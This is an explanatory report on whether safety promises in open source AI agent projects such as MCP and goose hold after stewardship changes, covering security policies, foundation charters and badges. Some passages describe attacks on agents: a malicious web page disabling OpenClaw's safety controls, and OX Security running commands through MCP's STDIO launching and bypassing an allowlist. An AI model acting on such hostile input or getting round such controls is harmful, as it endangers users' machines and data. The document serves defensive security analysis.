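# Do safety commitments survive when open source agent projects change stewards?

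## What is promised, by whom, and what counts as keeping it?

An AI agent is software that lets a language model take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Open source agent projects write this software in public, under licences that let anyone read, copy and change the code. Examples include Codex, from the AI company OpenAI, and goose, from the payments company Block. Many agents reach outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic started.

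Few people read an agent's code before they install it, so they rely on its makers' promises, such as that someone will fix reported flaws or that the agent will ask before it does something risky. A safety commitment is a public promise of this sort. But the makers can change. Block and Anthropic gave goose and MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025, and the founder of another agent, OpenClaw, went to work for OpenAI. A project's steward is the person, company or foundation that controls its code, name and releases at a given time. A maintainer is a person with the right to accept changes or publish releases. The question is whether one steward's safety commitments still hold after another steward takes over.

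Safety commitments matter more for agents than for most software, because an agent acts with its user's permissions, and a change of settings can do damage with no attacker involved. The documentation of goose lists four permission modes, and the default is the most permissive, which lets the agent change and delete files without asking. Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs with network access off and can normally write only inside the folder where the user is working. One line in a configuration file turns the network on. If a later maintainer made that line the default, everyone who installed the update would have an agent able to send data out of the machine, and many of them might never notice. An agent's permissions also make security flaws dangerous. In every version of OpenClaw before 2026.1.29, according to the University of Toronto's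 *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, a malicious web page could switch off the safety controls and run any command.

### Five kinds of promise

A project normally states its promises about reported flaws in its security policy, a file named SECURITY.md that sets out how to report a flaw, what counts as one and which versions get fixes. In its short *Security Policy* for one repository of tools, the Apache Software Foundation gives two private channels for reports, asks people not to open public issues, and supports only the latest state of the code. The *Security Policy* of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is more ambitious. MCP has several official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build on the standard. Maintainers who receive a report about one SDK check whether the others share the flaw, so that the fixes can be released together.

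The MCP policy also refers to a list of intentional behaviours that do not count as flaws. For example, if a program launches an MCP server on the same machine and the only harm is that one can crash the other, the maintainers treat that as an ordinary bug. This exclusion is reasonable because a malicious server on that machine can already run arbitrary code. But a later steward could narrow the promise by adding to the list, without changing any of the wording about reporting.

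Some projects add a deadline. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* gives maintainers of a Tier 1 SDK, the best-supported grade, seven days to resolve a critical bug. A security flaw counts as critical if it scores 7.0 or higher on CVSS, a ten-point severity scale. The project's original proposal for the tiers referred to resolving "security and critical bugs" within seven days, which on its own suggests that medium-severity flaws would qualify too. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body that sets security practices, requires any project that wants even the lowest badge under its *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (All Levels)* to give a first reply to a vulnerability report within 14 days.

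The second kind of promise is the support period, the time during which an old version still gets fixes. Three Model Context Protocol (MCP) SDKs set it differently. The TypeScript SDK's README promises version 1 bug fixes and security updates for at least six months after version 2 ships. The Python SDK's *Migration Guide* says version 1 "keeps receiving" critical fixes and security patches, in a sentence that gives no end date. The C# SDK's maintainers patch critical bugs in the latest major version and the one before it, and they decide which bugs are critical. Because the C# support period is counted in versions, a steward can shorten it without editing the policy by releasing major versions faster.

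A safe default is a protective setting that is on unless the user turns it off, like the closed network in Codex. MCP cannot ship such defaults because other people write the programs that use it, so it makes recommendations to them. The tools chapter of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) says there "SHOULD" be a human in the loop who can deny any use of a tool. In technical standards, "SHOULD" in capitals marks advice that an implementer may depart from for a good reason, whereas "MUST" allows no exceptions. The current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), uses "MUST" for certain bookkeeping fields in every request and keeps "SHOULD" for the human veto.

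Release integrity is the promise that the program a user downloads is the one the maintainers built. OpenSSF's silver badge requires projects to sign their releases cryptographically and keep the private key off the site that distributes them, so that someone who breaks into the site cannot forge a release. This protects well against outsiders but does very little when a project changes stewards, because a signature proves only that the signer held the key. If the key passes to the new steward, the new releases verify just as the old ones did. The top level of OpenSSF's separate Baseline comes closer to addressing this by requiring projects to explain how to check the expected identity of the person or process behind a release.

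The last promise is to stay open and independent. This matters for safety because users who distrust a new steward can carry on with the code themselves only if the licence allows it. OpenSSF's Baseline requires an open source licence "while active", so a dormant project has no such obligation. OpenSSF's gold badge also requires at least two significant contributors who are not associated with each other. MCP signals its independence in the copyright line of a feed that carries Model Context Protocol's *Beta SDKs for the 2026-07-28 MCP Spec Release Candidate Are Here* (2026). The line lists the owner as "Model Context Protocol a Series of LF Projects, LLC", a Linux Foundation entity, and refers readers to that entity for the trademark policy.

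### No warranty, and a file anyone in charge can edit

All these promises come with a licence that disclaims them. Agent projects commonly choose either the MIT licence or the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0*. The MIT licence, which the lawyer Mitchell (2016) explains in *The MIT License, Line by Line*, grants broad rights to use, change and sell the software, but provides it "as is", "without warranty of any kind, express or implied". Section 7 of the Apache licence also provides the software "as is", unless the law requires more or the parties have agreed otherwise in writing. Neither licence restricts what users may do with the software, though some newer AI licences do.

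Section 9 of the Apache licence is more relevant to a change of steward. It lets anyone who redistributes the software accept warranty or liability obligations towards customers, but "only on Your own behalf", not on behalf of any other contributor. A company that sells a support contract for an agent therefore binds only itself. If a foundation or a buyer takes over the project a year later, the licence gives that company's customers no claim against the new steward.

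A security policy is a statement of what the present maintainers intend to do, kept in an ordinary text file. *Adding a security policy to your repository*, a guide from GitHub, the website where most of these projects keep their code, lists nine short steps, ending with a click to save the change to the project. Rewriting the policy later takes the same click. A project can require a second person to approve each change, but according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, such rules are optional and by default do not apply to administrators, who are the people most likely to be new after a handover. OpenSSF's Baseline requires someone other than the author to approve every change to the main code, but only at Level 3, the highest of its three levels.

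The security policy for the MCP reference servers, a set of sample programs, has changed substantially. In the earlier version, Anthropic called security its top priority and invited reports through HackerOne, a service that passes researchers' findings to companies. The later version, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, says the repository is "not eligible" for vulnerability reports because the programs are teaching examples and unfit for production. Neither version is dated, so the change can't be linked to the donation, and the reason given is fair. Still, anyone who installed the servers relying on the first version lost the promise even though the software on their machine had not changed.

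### What a steward holds, and how it passes on

Control of a project comes down to control of a few assets.

| Asset | What its holder can do |
| - | - |
| Repository | Accept or refuse changes, rewrite the security policy, and decide who else may |
| Name on a package registry, such as npm or PyPI | Publish the version that other programs download under that name |
| Signing keys | Produce releases that pass users' checks as genuine |
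| Domain | Move or rewrite the documentation and the address for reports |
| Trademark | Decide who may use the project's name |
| Update channel | Send new code to machines that already run the agent |

One steward need not hold all of these assets. The Apache licence, for example, licenses the code to everybody but, in section 6, withholds the trademark. Advice on handing over a project is mostly about not losing such assets. *Sustainable Research Software Hand-Over* (Fehr, Himpe and colleagues, 2019), a guide for academic programmers, recommends that at least two people always have administrator access to everything, including servers, domain names and mailing lists, so that a project does not depend on "the health and goodwill of a single individual". OpenSSF's silver badge requires that a project be able to accept changes and publish releases within a week of losing any one person, and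 suggests a lockbox for keys and a will for the legal rights. These measures are sensible, but they only secure the successor's access. Fehr and colleagues' five minimal requirements for handing over a large project are a licence, clear ownership of contributions, access to resources, documented branches of the code and a main branch that works. They do not include telling the successor what users have been promised.

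Control passes in four ways. First, a company may donate its project to a foundation, as Block and Anthropic did. The name and trademark then move to the foundation, and often the domain does too. For example, goose's manual moved from a Block address to its own domain. The same engineers may keep accepting changes, in which case users see little difference. Second, someone may buy the project or hire its founder. Hiring the founder can leave formal ownership of every asset unchanged, even though the person who used to answer security emails now works for an employer with other priorities.

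Handover to a new maintainer is the least visible way to change stewards, since it can consist of one volunteer giving another the passwords. Fehr and colleagues advise a period in which the old and new developers overlap, which costs money and requires the old developer to still be around. The fourth way is the fork, a copy of the code that somebody develops separately. A forker gets the code but nothing else listed in the table. Existing users stay with the original, or whatever remains of it, until they choose to switch.

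### On paper and in practice

After a change of steward, a commitment can remain in a project's documents but no longer be followed in practice, and the reverse also happens. The MCP specification's sentence about the human in the loop is the same in the November 2024 version, when MCP was Anthropic's, and the July 2026 version, after the donation. That does not show whether agents let users refuse a tool call. goose connects to tools through MCP and by default does not ask users for approval before calling them. Block's *Goose Permission Modes* shows that it did not ask under Block either, so the donation did not remove this protection from goose. Comparing the two versions of the specification would not have been enough to establish that.

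One can measure whether a commitment survives in practice by how long fixes take, which versions get them, what the default settings are, and how many people are on duty. The TypeScript promise can be tested this way now. Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK* presents version 2 as the stable line, built for the specification of 28 July 2026. Counted from that date, the six months for version 1 run until late January 2027. Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records a version 1 release, number 1.32.2, on 23 October, so someone is still maintaining the old line. That release is limited evidence, though, because its two fixes concerned type definitions and the timing of registration, and neither was a security patch. An automated account named claude[bot] made one of the fixes and raised the version number, so regular releases may reveal less than they used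 to about how many people work on them.

The number of maintainers matters because someone must have time to fix the flaws a project promises to fix. Programmers use the term "bus factor" for the number of people whose sudden loss would stall a project. OpenSSF recommends a bus factor of two for its silver badge and requires it for gold. Joining a foundation does not settle who does the work. The Linux Foundation's *Security* page directs people who find a flaw in a member project's software to that project's own reporting process.

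### Four questions for any mechanism

Charters, licences, laws, technical controls and funding arrangements all have some claim to hold a later steward to an earlier promise. Four questions help to compare them:

1. Who can change it alone?
2. Who can enforce it?
3. Does it reach forks?
4. Who pays for the work?

MCP's seven-day deadline for critical bugs is harder to change than most promises, because no single maintainer can alter it. Changing the tiers requires a Process SEP, a formal proposal to amend the project's rules. But the maintainers have some control over how their compliance is measured. The clock starts when an issue is labelled "P0" and stops when the issue closes, and the maintainers whose speed is being measured apply that label. Maintainers of a Tier 1 SDK must also sort new issues within two business days, which limits how long they can leave one unlabelled. However, under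 MCP's security policy, people must report security flaws privately and never through public issues. Unless the maintainers also open a labelled issue, the worst flaws may not be counted.

The project's SDK Working Group can move a slow SDK to a lower tier, which is the only penalty. It may do so when issues have gone unaddressed for two months, more than eight times the promised week. A user whose agent stays vulnerable in the meantime can only complain. The deadline doesn't apply to forks, because the tiers grade only MCP's own SDKs. *SDK Tiers* also provides no budget, so meeting the seven-day deadline depends on some employer or volunteer being willing to drop other work when a critical report comes in.

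## What does a foundation oblige a project to do about security?

A project that joins a foundation usually comes under a technical charter, a founding document that sets out who makes decisions and how the rules can change. A charter is much harder to edit than a security policy, so it could hold later stewards to earlier promises if someone wrote them into it. The Linux Foundation charters for KernelCI (2026) and OpenSearch (2024) show to what extent these projects did so. KernelCI tests the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, on many kinds of hardware, and OpenSearch is a suite of search and analytics software. The two charters follow the same template so closely that KernelCI's voting rules still refer to a section 7.c, which exists in OpenSearch's charter but not in KernelCI's. So their terms are probably a fair guide to other Linux Foundation projects.

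### What the charter protects

Both projects are part of LF Projects, LLC, a Delaware "series" company, which can contain many compartments, each with its own property and debts. Every project gets its own compartment. LF Projects holds title to each project's trademarks, while the project owns its GitHub and social media accounts and its domain names.

This takes several important assets out of private hands, so a founder who leaves cannot sell the name or take the domain. But neither charter lists the project's package registry accounts, signing keys or update channel, which are the assets someone would need to send harmful code to existing users.

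A technical steering committee makes the decisions. KernelCI's has four voting members: three who are elected and the head of its infrastructure committee. If two members work for the same company, they share one vote, and the committee must hold an election to fill the gap. This guards against a company taking over a project by hiring the people in charge. OpenSearch's charter has no such limit. In both projects, the committee can change how its members are chosen and only has to record the change in the repository.

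The charters of KernelCI and OpenSearch let the committee that oversees the project write a security policy, but do not require it to. Both list "security issue reporting policies" among the things that the committee's oversight "may include". The word "security" appears nowhere else in OpenSearch's charter, and only once more in KernelCI's, in a mission statement about the security of the Linux kernel rather than of KernelCI's own software. Neither charter sets a deadline for fixes or a support period, and neither requires a committee to keep the policy it inherits. KernelCI's charter does say that its infrastructure committee "shall" maintain policies for secure operation, but those policies cover only the services that KernelCI runs, such as its web dashboard.

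Contributors must also follow the policies that LF Projects adopts for all its projects. In September 2025 LF Projects listed seven policies, on antitrust, conduct, general operation, privacy, telemetry, terms of use and trademarks, but none on security. Its parent organisation, the Linux Foundation, lists eleven policies, including one on security, but that policy leaves the handling of flaws to each project. LF Projects could impose more without a vote by the projects, and a new policy takes effect 30 days after LF Projects publishes it.

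The charters make some decisions harder than others. For KernelCI, the voting rules work out like this:

| Decision | Fewest committee votes that suffice | Outside approval |
| - | - | - |
| Change the policy on security reports | 2 of 4 | None |
| Adopt a code of conduct | 2 of 4 | Series Manager |
| Accept code under a different licence | 3 of 4 | None |
| Amend the charter | 3 of 4 | LF Projects |

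Half the members make a quorum, and an ordinary decision needs a majority of those present, so two people at a thinly attended meeting can rewrite the policy on security reports. The licence and even the code of conduct are better protected. Changes to the code of conduct need approval from the Series Manager, who manages the project's compartment of the company.

A project that wanted to bind its successors could put a safety commitment in its charter. If an agent's charter said the agent must ask before deleting files, a later committee would need a two-thirds vote and the consent of LF Projects to remove the rule. Neither KernelCI nor OpenSearch has done this with its security promises.

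Users would still have no way to enforce such a clause. The charters bind the people who take part in a project, and LF Projects approves amendments and licenses the trademark. The only kind of breach that both charters tell people to report is a lack of openness. Under the openness clause, the output of all discussions "should be made open and easily visible to all", with no exception for unfixed security flaws. Maintainers who keep reports of these flaws private, as they should, are relying on their own policy and common sense.

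### The Agentic AI Foundation's three phases

A foundation can also impose security requirements as a condition of joining. A project applies to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) by opening a public issue on GitHub. Under the procedure in place in June 2026, more than half of all Technical Committee members must vote in favour before the Governing Board makes the final decision. *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*, the foundation's advice to applicants, mentions security once, in saying that a project should show it is ready to operate in the open "with clear governance and security practices". It does not define those practices or set a minimum.

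In September 2026 the foundation added an entry level called Sandbox. *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026), by AAIF chief technology officer Manik Surtani, explains that the foundation had copied its entry requirements from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the Linux Foundation group built around Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. The CNCF started in 2015 with mature, widely used software, so it could require wide use. Agent software, by contrast, is about two years old. MCP and goose met the requirements easily, but the requirements excluded newer work, such as a popular developer tool with a single maintainer.

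| Phase | What a project must show |
| - | - |
| Sandbox | A working implementation, a named and active maintainer, and either early outside interest or a credible case that the project needs to exist |
| Growth | Production use by two unaffiliated organisations, commits from at least two organisations over six months, and a written growth plan that a sponsor on the Technical Committee accepts |
| Impact | Adoption on a wide scale |

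A Sandbox project gets standard infrastructure but, in Surtani's words, "No funding, no marketing, no scanning." Scanning presumably means automated checks of the code for licence problems and known flaws. The project has a checkpoint after six months, and if it has not applied for Growth after twelve, it faces a discussion about whether to archive it. The AAIF announced Sandbox only in September 2026, so no project can have reached the twelve-month point yet.

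None of these tests concerns security. The three measures that Surtani describes for every phase are adoption, community and commitment to the foundation. A security requirement could still come from the longer policy that the post summarises, or from the onboarding step meant to align accepted projects with Linux Foundation standards. But under the tests Surtani announced, a project with one maintainer, no security policy and unscanned code could carry the foundation's name.

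Surtani calls Sandbox status a "home and a neutral flag, nothing more", and warns lone maintainers whose projects suddenly become popular that they are in "the highest-risk position in open source". But users who see a project's Sandbox status may never read the post. The NeoNephos Foundation addresses this by telling users directly to evaluate projects at its entry stage "with care", because it sets no requirements there for governance or production readiness.

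The Growth tests should help indirectly with changes of steward. If two organisations have been committing code for six months, the departure of one is less likely to leave nobody in charge. The test is fairly weak, though, since a commit can be a spelling correction. Surtani treats archiving under the exit clock as a sign that the system works, which is reasonable for the foundation, because it would soon fill up with dead projects if it never removed any. The exit clock is harder to judge from a user's point of view, because someone who has given an archived agent access to their email needs to know that fixes are about to stop, and the announced rules don't require anyone to warn users or to patch the software for a last few months.

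### Groups that ask for more

The CNCF requires an outside security audit and an OpenSSF badge before a project can graduate to its highest level. The AAIF took its adoption bar from the CNCF, but Surtani's account of the phases includes no equivalent of either requirement.

Several other Linux Foundation groups use the badge. At the Academy Software Foundation, which hosts software for making films, projects earn it as part of the normal lifecycle, according to the foundation's *OpenSSF Best Practices Badge FAQ*. LF Energy, which hosts software for power systems, tells its Sandbox projects to start on the lowest badge "immediately", because the roughly 65 criteria take weeks to complete properly. It expects projects to reach the next stage, Incubation, within a year. For Incubation, LF Energy's *Project Lifecycle* also asks for a roadmap covering at least the next year, in line with the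 silver badge. A November 2020 draft by LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's group for AI and data projects, would have required the silver badge for Incubation. The draft shows that people running an AI foundation already thought such a requirement reasonable then.

OpenSSF's practice suggests that rules like these would not drive away the young projects that Sandbox is meant to attract. OpenSSF has its own Sandbox stage, and its security baseline for projects begins there, with strong protection for credentials. OpenSSF says it phases in the requirements to let contributors innovate quickly with security built in. Surtani argues for Sandbox on the grounds that governance is easy to set up early and hard to add later. The same is surely true of security practices. If every project had to have a private address for reports, a lone maintainer would spend perhaps an hour setting one up.

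It also matters who can repeal a requirement. The Academy Software Foundation's *Project Lifecycle* requires a majority vote of both the foundation's Technical Advisory Council and its Governing Board to change the document. A new maintainer who takes over one of the foundation's projects can edit that project's security policy immediately but can't alter the lifecycle rules. This is the main advantage of a foundation-wide rule over a promise in a repository, although the foundation can still change the rule.

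Groups differ in the same way over how projects handle reported flaws. LF Decentralized Trust, which hosts blockchain software, has one policy for receiving reports, issuing advisories and keeping the list of people who hear about a flaw early. Projects may choose among documented alternatives within the policy's limits. LF Networking leaves each project to write its own policy, but its staff will pass on a report if the sender cannot find the right contact, according to *LFN Vulnerability Reporting*. This modest service is useful after a handover, when the address in the security policy may belong to somebody who has left.

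The Apache Software Foundation keeps a security team for all its projects. Its *board policy* assigns the team to advise projects and coordinate the handling of vulnerabilities. Since the team belongs to the foundation, it remains when a project's volunteers move on. When too few people are left to oversee a project, the board can formally end support by retiring it to the Attic, where the code remains available but Apache makes no further releases or fixes. Users can then find out that they have lost support, which is better than relying on a security policy that stays online after the people who wrote it have left.

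The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is now also pushing the Linux Foundation toward written security policies. In response, the foundation's *Step 2* advises projects that handle vulnerabilities informally to write down and publish their practices. OpenSSF's *The CRA Stewards One Pager* lists a foundation's duties, which include providing a cybersecurity policy for each affected project to adopt. Neither document changes the charters, which still make a security policy optional.

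### What a badge can show

OpenSSF offers three ways to check a project's practices: the Best Practices badge, the Baseline and Scorecard. The badge is a questionnaire with passing, silver and gold levels. Some of its criteria, like the 14-day reply limit, are safety commitments in the full sense, but others are not about security. For example, one of the first is that the project's website must describe succinctly what the software does. The Baseline concentrates on security controls.

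Projects answer the questions for both lists themselves. On *GreenGuard Cyber AI*, its page for a project working through the Baseline, OpenSSF explains that projects "voluntarily self-certify" and that no set of practices can guarantee that software has no vulnerabilities or that a project will keep a healthy community. The second caveat matters when a project changes stewards. A maintainer may have answered every question truthfully two years ago, when three people shared the work. If two of them had since left and nobody had updated the answers, the badge would look the same today.

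Scorecard, by contrast, is a program that inspects a repository and scores it on things such as whether changes are reviewed before they go in, whether the project has a security policy and whether it has been active recently. Anyone can run it, with or without the maintainers' help, and run it again after a handover. A second run would show if a new maintainer had stopped having changes reviewed. But Scorecard checks only that a security policy exists, so a project that leaves its security mailbox unanswered gets the same mark for its policy as one that runs its mailbox well.

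Of these checks, only an outside audit like the one the CNCF requires has an independent person study the software closely. It is expensive, and it describes the code as it stood on one date, under one set of maintainers.

It is hard to test whether any of this makes software safer. A project that makes reporting easy should receive more vulnerability reports, so comparing report counts between projects with and without good practices could easily make the better-run ones look worse. The time from a report to a fix would be more informative.

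### Do the rules get stricter when a community takes over?

The best evidence on how governance changes comes from *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025). The study compared the earliest and latest versions of GOVERNANCE.md, the file in which many GitHub projects write down who decides what, for 637 projects. It used language-processing software to identify who acts in each rule, what that person or body does, and how strongly the rule binds, from "can" to "must". It then sorted the actors into 20 categories and the actions into seven, and counted how many categories each project used.

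The average number of categories of actor rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and of action from 3.86 to 4.46. Later files are longer, which could produce such a rise on its own, so the researchers also drew equal numbers of rules from each version. The increases shrank to about 0.2 but did not vanish. Noori and colleagues also measured how evenly a project's rules were spread across the categories, using entropy:

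$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of a project's rules that falls in category $k$. $H$ is zero if all the rules concern one kind of actor, and it rises as the rules spread out across categories. For actors, $H$ rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.87 bits. The share of rules about oversight bodies grew from 1.55% to 2.70%.

The rules did not become more binding. The mix of "may", "should" and "must" hardly changed, and permissions outnumbered prohibitions by about 40 to 1. Actions that involve payments or penalties made up 0.07% of the total in the earliest versions and 0.05% in the latest. So as their community governance developed, these projects defined more jobs and committees but wrote almost nothing about who pays for the work or what happens to someone who doesn't do it. KernelCI's charter fits this pattern, with several committees and a list of things that oversight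 "may include".

The study has serious limits as evidence about safety. Noori and colleagues analysed what projects wrote, which may differ from what they did. They did not measure security, so the study leaves open whether community governance leads to faster fixes or safer defaults. Their data end in 2022, before today's agent projects existed. In 358 of the 637 projects the two versions date from the same day, so the main comparisons rest on at most 279 projects. The paper also contains errors. In the results, the text gives a fall of 6.1 percentage points for one category of action, but the accompanying table gives a fall of 0.63, too small to distinguish from no change. The paper's discussion agrees with the table. The two people who checked the classification of actions reportedly agreed 82% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Kappa discounts agreement by chance and can't be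 higher than the raw agreement, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The broad finding, that rules become more numerous but not stricter, doesn't depend on either error.

### Neutrality and labour

A common complaint is that foundations provide neutrality but not labour. They can stop a company from seizing a project's name, but somebody still has to fix the flaws. The foundations largely accept this description. The Agentic AI Foundation says that after a project joins, "The project team keeps doing the work", while the foundation looks after infrastructure and visibility. Apache goes further and forbids its projects to pay for primary development with money donated to the foundation, according to Apache Software Foundation's *project requirements*, though that overview marks the rule "citation needed". Even where the law gives a foundation its own duties, maintainers remain responsible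 for repairs. Academy Software Foundation's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* tells them to notify the Linux Foundation at once if attackers are exploiting a flaw, but to do so "while you fix the problem, never instead of fixing it".

The foundations reply that neutral governance attracts contributors. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) argues that programmers hesitate to work on a project a competitor owns, and that neutral governance removes this obstacle. Surtani tells lone maintainers that a neutral home "gives you something to recruit co-maintainers into". The AAIF also reports that its members are contributing code and joining working groups as well as paying fees. It gives projects some help in kind, including computing credits for automated tests and AI coding tools for maintainers, which may reduce the hours a fix takes.

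This is a plausible reply, and the AAIF has a partial test of it. Sandbox projects must attract commits from a second organisation before they can graduate, and Surtani has promised to publish at every annual review how many projects were accepted, graduated and archived. If hardly any projects graduate, neutrality is not bringing in enough people. A high graduation rate would be less conclusive, because a company may join a project to add the features it needs and still have no interest in answering security reports. The AAIF could settle the question by publishing how long its projects take to fix reported flaws, before and after they join.

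Foundations can also raise money for a particular project, and the Linux Foundation does this through a separate body. *The KernelCI Initiative Directed Fund Participation Agreement* (Linux Foundation, 2018) describes a fund that exists to "raise, budget and spend funds" in support of the technical project, with its own charter and governing board. Under the technical charter, the steering committee can set a policy on security reports but has no budget, and its formal link to the fund is one member who acts as the main contact. The governing board has the money, but the technical charter doesn't require it to spend any on fixing flaws. The companies behind the fund could also stop paying without breaching the technical charter.

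## What changed for MCP and goose after their companies gave them away?

Anthropic and Block announced their donations on 9 December 2025, and users of both projects were told that little would change. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* promises that MCP's governance model "will remain unchanged". In the donation notice on the MCP blog, the maintainers wrote, "For MCP little changes." When goose's code moved to a new address four months later, the engineer Neale wrote in *goose repo and site migrating to aaif* that everything else "remains the same".

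The donation moved MCP's name into its own compartment of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that also holds KernelCI and OpenSearch. Under MCP's governance rules, contributors keep the copyright in their new work and license it to everyone, normally under the Apache licence. The AAIF is a "directed fund", a pool of members' money with a board to spend it. According to the donation notice, the board decides on budgets, new members and new projects, while MCP keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction and daily operations, so its maintainers are responsible for the code and the security reports that come with it.

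Anthropic also promised to keep investing in MCP's development and to "maintain core infrastructure". This is the closest either company came to promising labour, but Anthropic specified no amount or end date. The other promises were about openness. In the launch announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said the donation ensures that MCP "stays open, neutral, and community-driven". Manik Surtani, then head of open source at Block, said that contributing goose would keep agentic AI "shaped by the community and driven by merit". Neither company promised anything specific about vulnerability reports, fixes or default settings when it donated its project.

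### Who has the final say in MCP

MCP's governance model was five months old when Anthropic gave the project away. *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025) had set out four levels of authority. Contributors propose changes. Maintainers run one part of the project, such as an SDK. Core Maintainers steer the specification and can veto a Maintainer's decision by majority vote. At the top, two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Soria Parra wrote "N/A" under the proposal's heading for security implications, although it gives two people administrator access to all of the project's infrastructure.

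This ladder is still in place, but some of the people on it have changed. In July 2025 the leads were Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-invented MCP, and David Soria Parra. Spahr-Summers is now emeritus, and Den Delimarsky holds the second lead position. Three former Core Maintainers are also emeritus, though some of them may have stepped down before the donation. In December the maintainers said that the same people were still making the decisions, but nobody promised that this would continue.

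Seats belong to individuals, not their employers. Soria Parra said this ensures that decisions put the protocol's integrity ahead of corporate interests, prevents any one organisation from capturing the project, and preserves continuity when people change jobs. The continuity argument is sound, because a maintainer who leaves Anthropic for a competitor keeps both the seat and their knowledge of past security decisions. Individual seats do less to limit corporate influence, because the rules don't stop one company from employing most of the group. KernelCI, by comparison, makes two committee members from the same company share a vote. MCP's list of leaders doesn't include their employers, so users would have to look each person up to judge the group's independence.

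The main legal addition is a check on changes to the governance rules. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment. After at least five days for comments, two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve it in a recorded vote, and then LF Projects must approve it. There are eight Core Maintainers, including the two leads, so an amendment probably needs six votes. But on paper, the leads could replace dissenting Core Maintainers before the vote. LF Projects' approval is therefore the only step the leads don't control, and Soria Parra's 2025 proposal included no comparable requirement.

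LF Projects has this say only over governance, so the maintainers can rewrite the security policy, add to the list of behaviours that don't count as flaws, or change an SDK's defaults without asking it.

### The dispute over local connections

An agent can use MCP to reach a tool over the internet or on its own machine. For a tool on the same machine, the agent's software starts the tool's server by running a command from a configuration file, and the two programs exchange text through standard input and output (STDIO). OX Security, which sells software security products, began its research in November 2025, before the donation. It contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, four weeks after the donation, and published on 15 April.

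OX complains that MCP's official SDKs run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the software reports an error only after running it. This is harmless if the user chose the command, but if an application lets a stranger supply or alter it, the stranger can do anything on that machine that the application can. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an agent that does online research. They suspected a library by LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, and then traced the behaviour to MCP's own code.

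OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes the problem as a critical flaw at the core of MCP. Its figures are of very different quality:

| Figure | Where it comes from | How far to trust it |
| - | - | - |
| More than 150 million downloads | Package download counts | Counts repeat downloads, and probably counts some installations twice |
| More than 7,000 servers | A scan of public internet addresses | A real count, but of exposed servers rather than successful attacks |
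| Up to 200,000 vulnerable instances | Extrapolation from the scan | A rough guess |
| Six live commercial platforms | OX ran commands on them | Direct evidence |
| Nine of 11 MCP server registries | Each accepted a harmless test package from OX | Direct evidence about the registries, not about MCP's code |

The double counting shows up in the breakdown from flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that is very critical of Anthropic and whose author promotes a rival tool. The post attributes 73 million downloads to MCP's Python SDK, 57 million to LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to many language models, and 22 million to FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, for a total of 152 million. But LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the Python SDK, so installing either of them can add to two of the totals. OX extrapolated the 200,000 figure from the 7,000 servers it found with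 STDIO active, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Such a server is at risk only if an outsider can influence the command.

OX also reports ten entries in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known security flaws. Its table has ten rows but only nine different CVE numbers, because two products share one. The Hacker News (2026) lists an eleventh product, Flowise, with its own number, which brings the total to ten. None of this undermines the central finding that OX ran commands on six companies' systems, which would have been serious even if the number of exposed servers were a tenth of the estimate.

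### The case for each side

Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was "expected". In a fuller reply, which flyingpenguin quotes from OX's report, Anthropic said it believed that "this design does represent a secure default". ITPro quotes another statement to OX, in which Anthropic rejected the report because the user must explicitly permit "the file change". That answer fits a coding assistant that asks before it edits its own configuration, but not a web application where a visitor supplies the command and the owner sees no prompt.

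The best argument for the design is that whoever can edit the configuration file can choose which programs run, so an attacker who can edit it already has power over the machine. Filtering the commands wouldn't help much either. A software developer commenting under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* pointed out that an attacker who controls both the startup command and the server could move the malicious code into the server, leaving a command that looks harmless. VentureBeat adds that a universal standard has to be able to launch all kinds of programs, and that strict limits would make it less universal.

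OX wants the protection in the SDK, where one change would reach everyone who updates. The best argument for this is that so many competent teams made the same mistake. The Hacker News lists five earlier flaws with the same root cause, reported independently over the previous year. One was in MCP Inspector, the project's own testing tool, and another was in the coding assistant Cursor. Carter Rees, a technology executive, told VentureBeat that when so many independent implementations fail in the same way, it "stops being a developer mistake".

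OX proposed four changes, some much better than others. One was a list of permitted commands. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already had such a list, and OX bypassed it in a single step. OX's supporters treat this as proof that application developers can't solve the problem, but it is also evidence against putting the same kind of list in the SDK. Another change would let the SDK launch only servers declared in a manifest, a file that describes them in advance. This would stop strangers from supplying commands directly, but it would not settle who may write the manifest.

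A third proposal, an explicit "dangerous mode" that developers must switch on before a command can include changing input, seems the most useful. It wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it would make web application developers notice the risk while writing the code, without affecting ordinary local use. The argument that filtering is futile doesn't apply, since this mode filters nothing. The last proposal was for registries to verify who publishes a server and require a signed description of it. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* notes that GitHub's installation was an exception in OX's tests, which suggests that security checks at that stage are practical.

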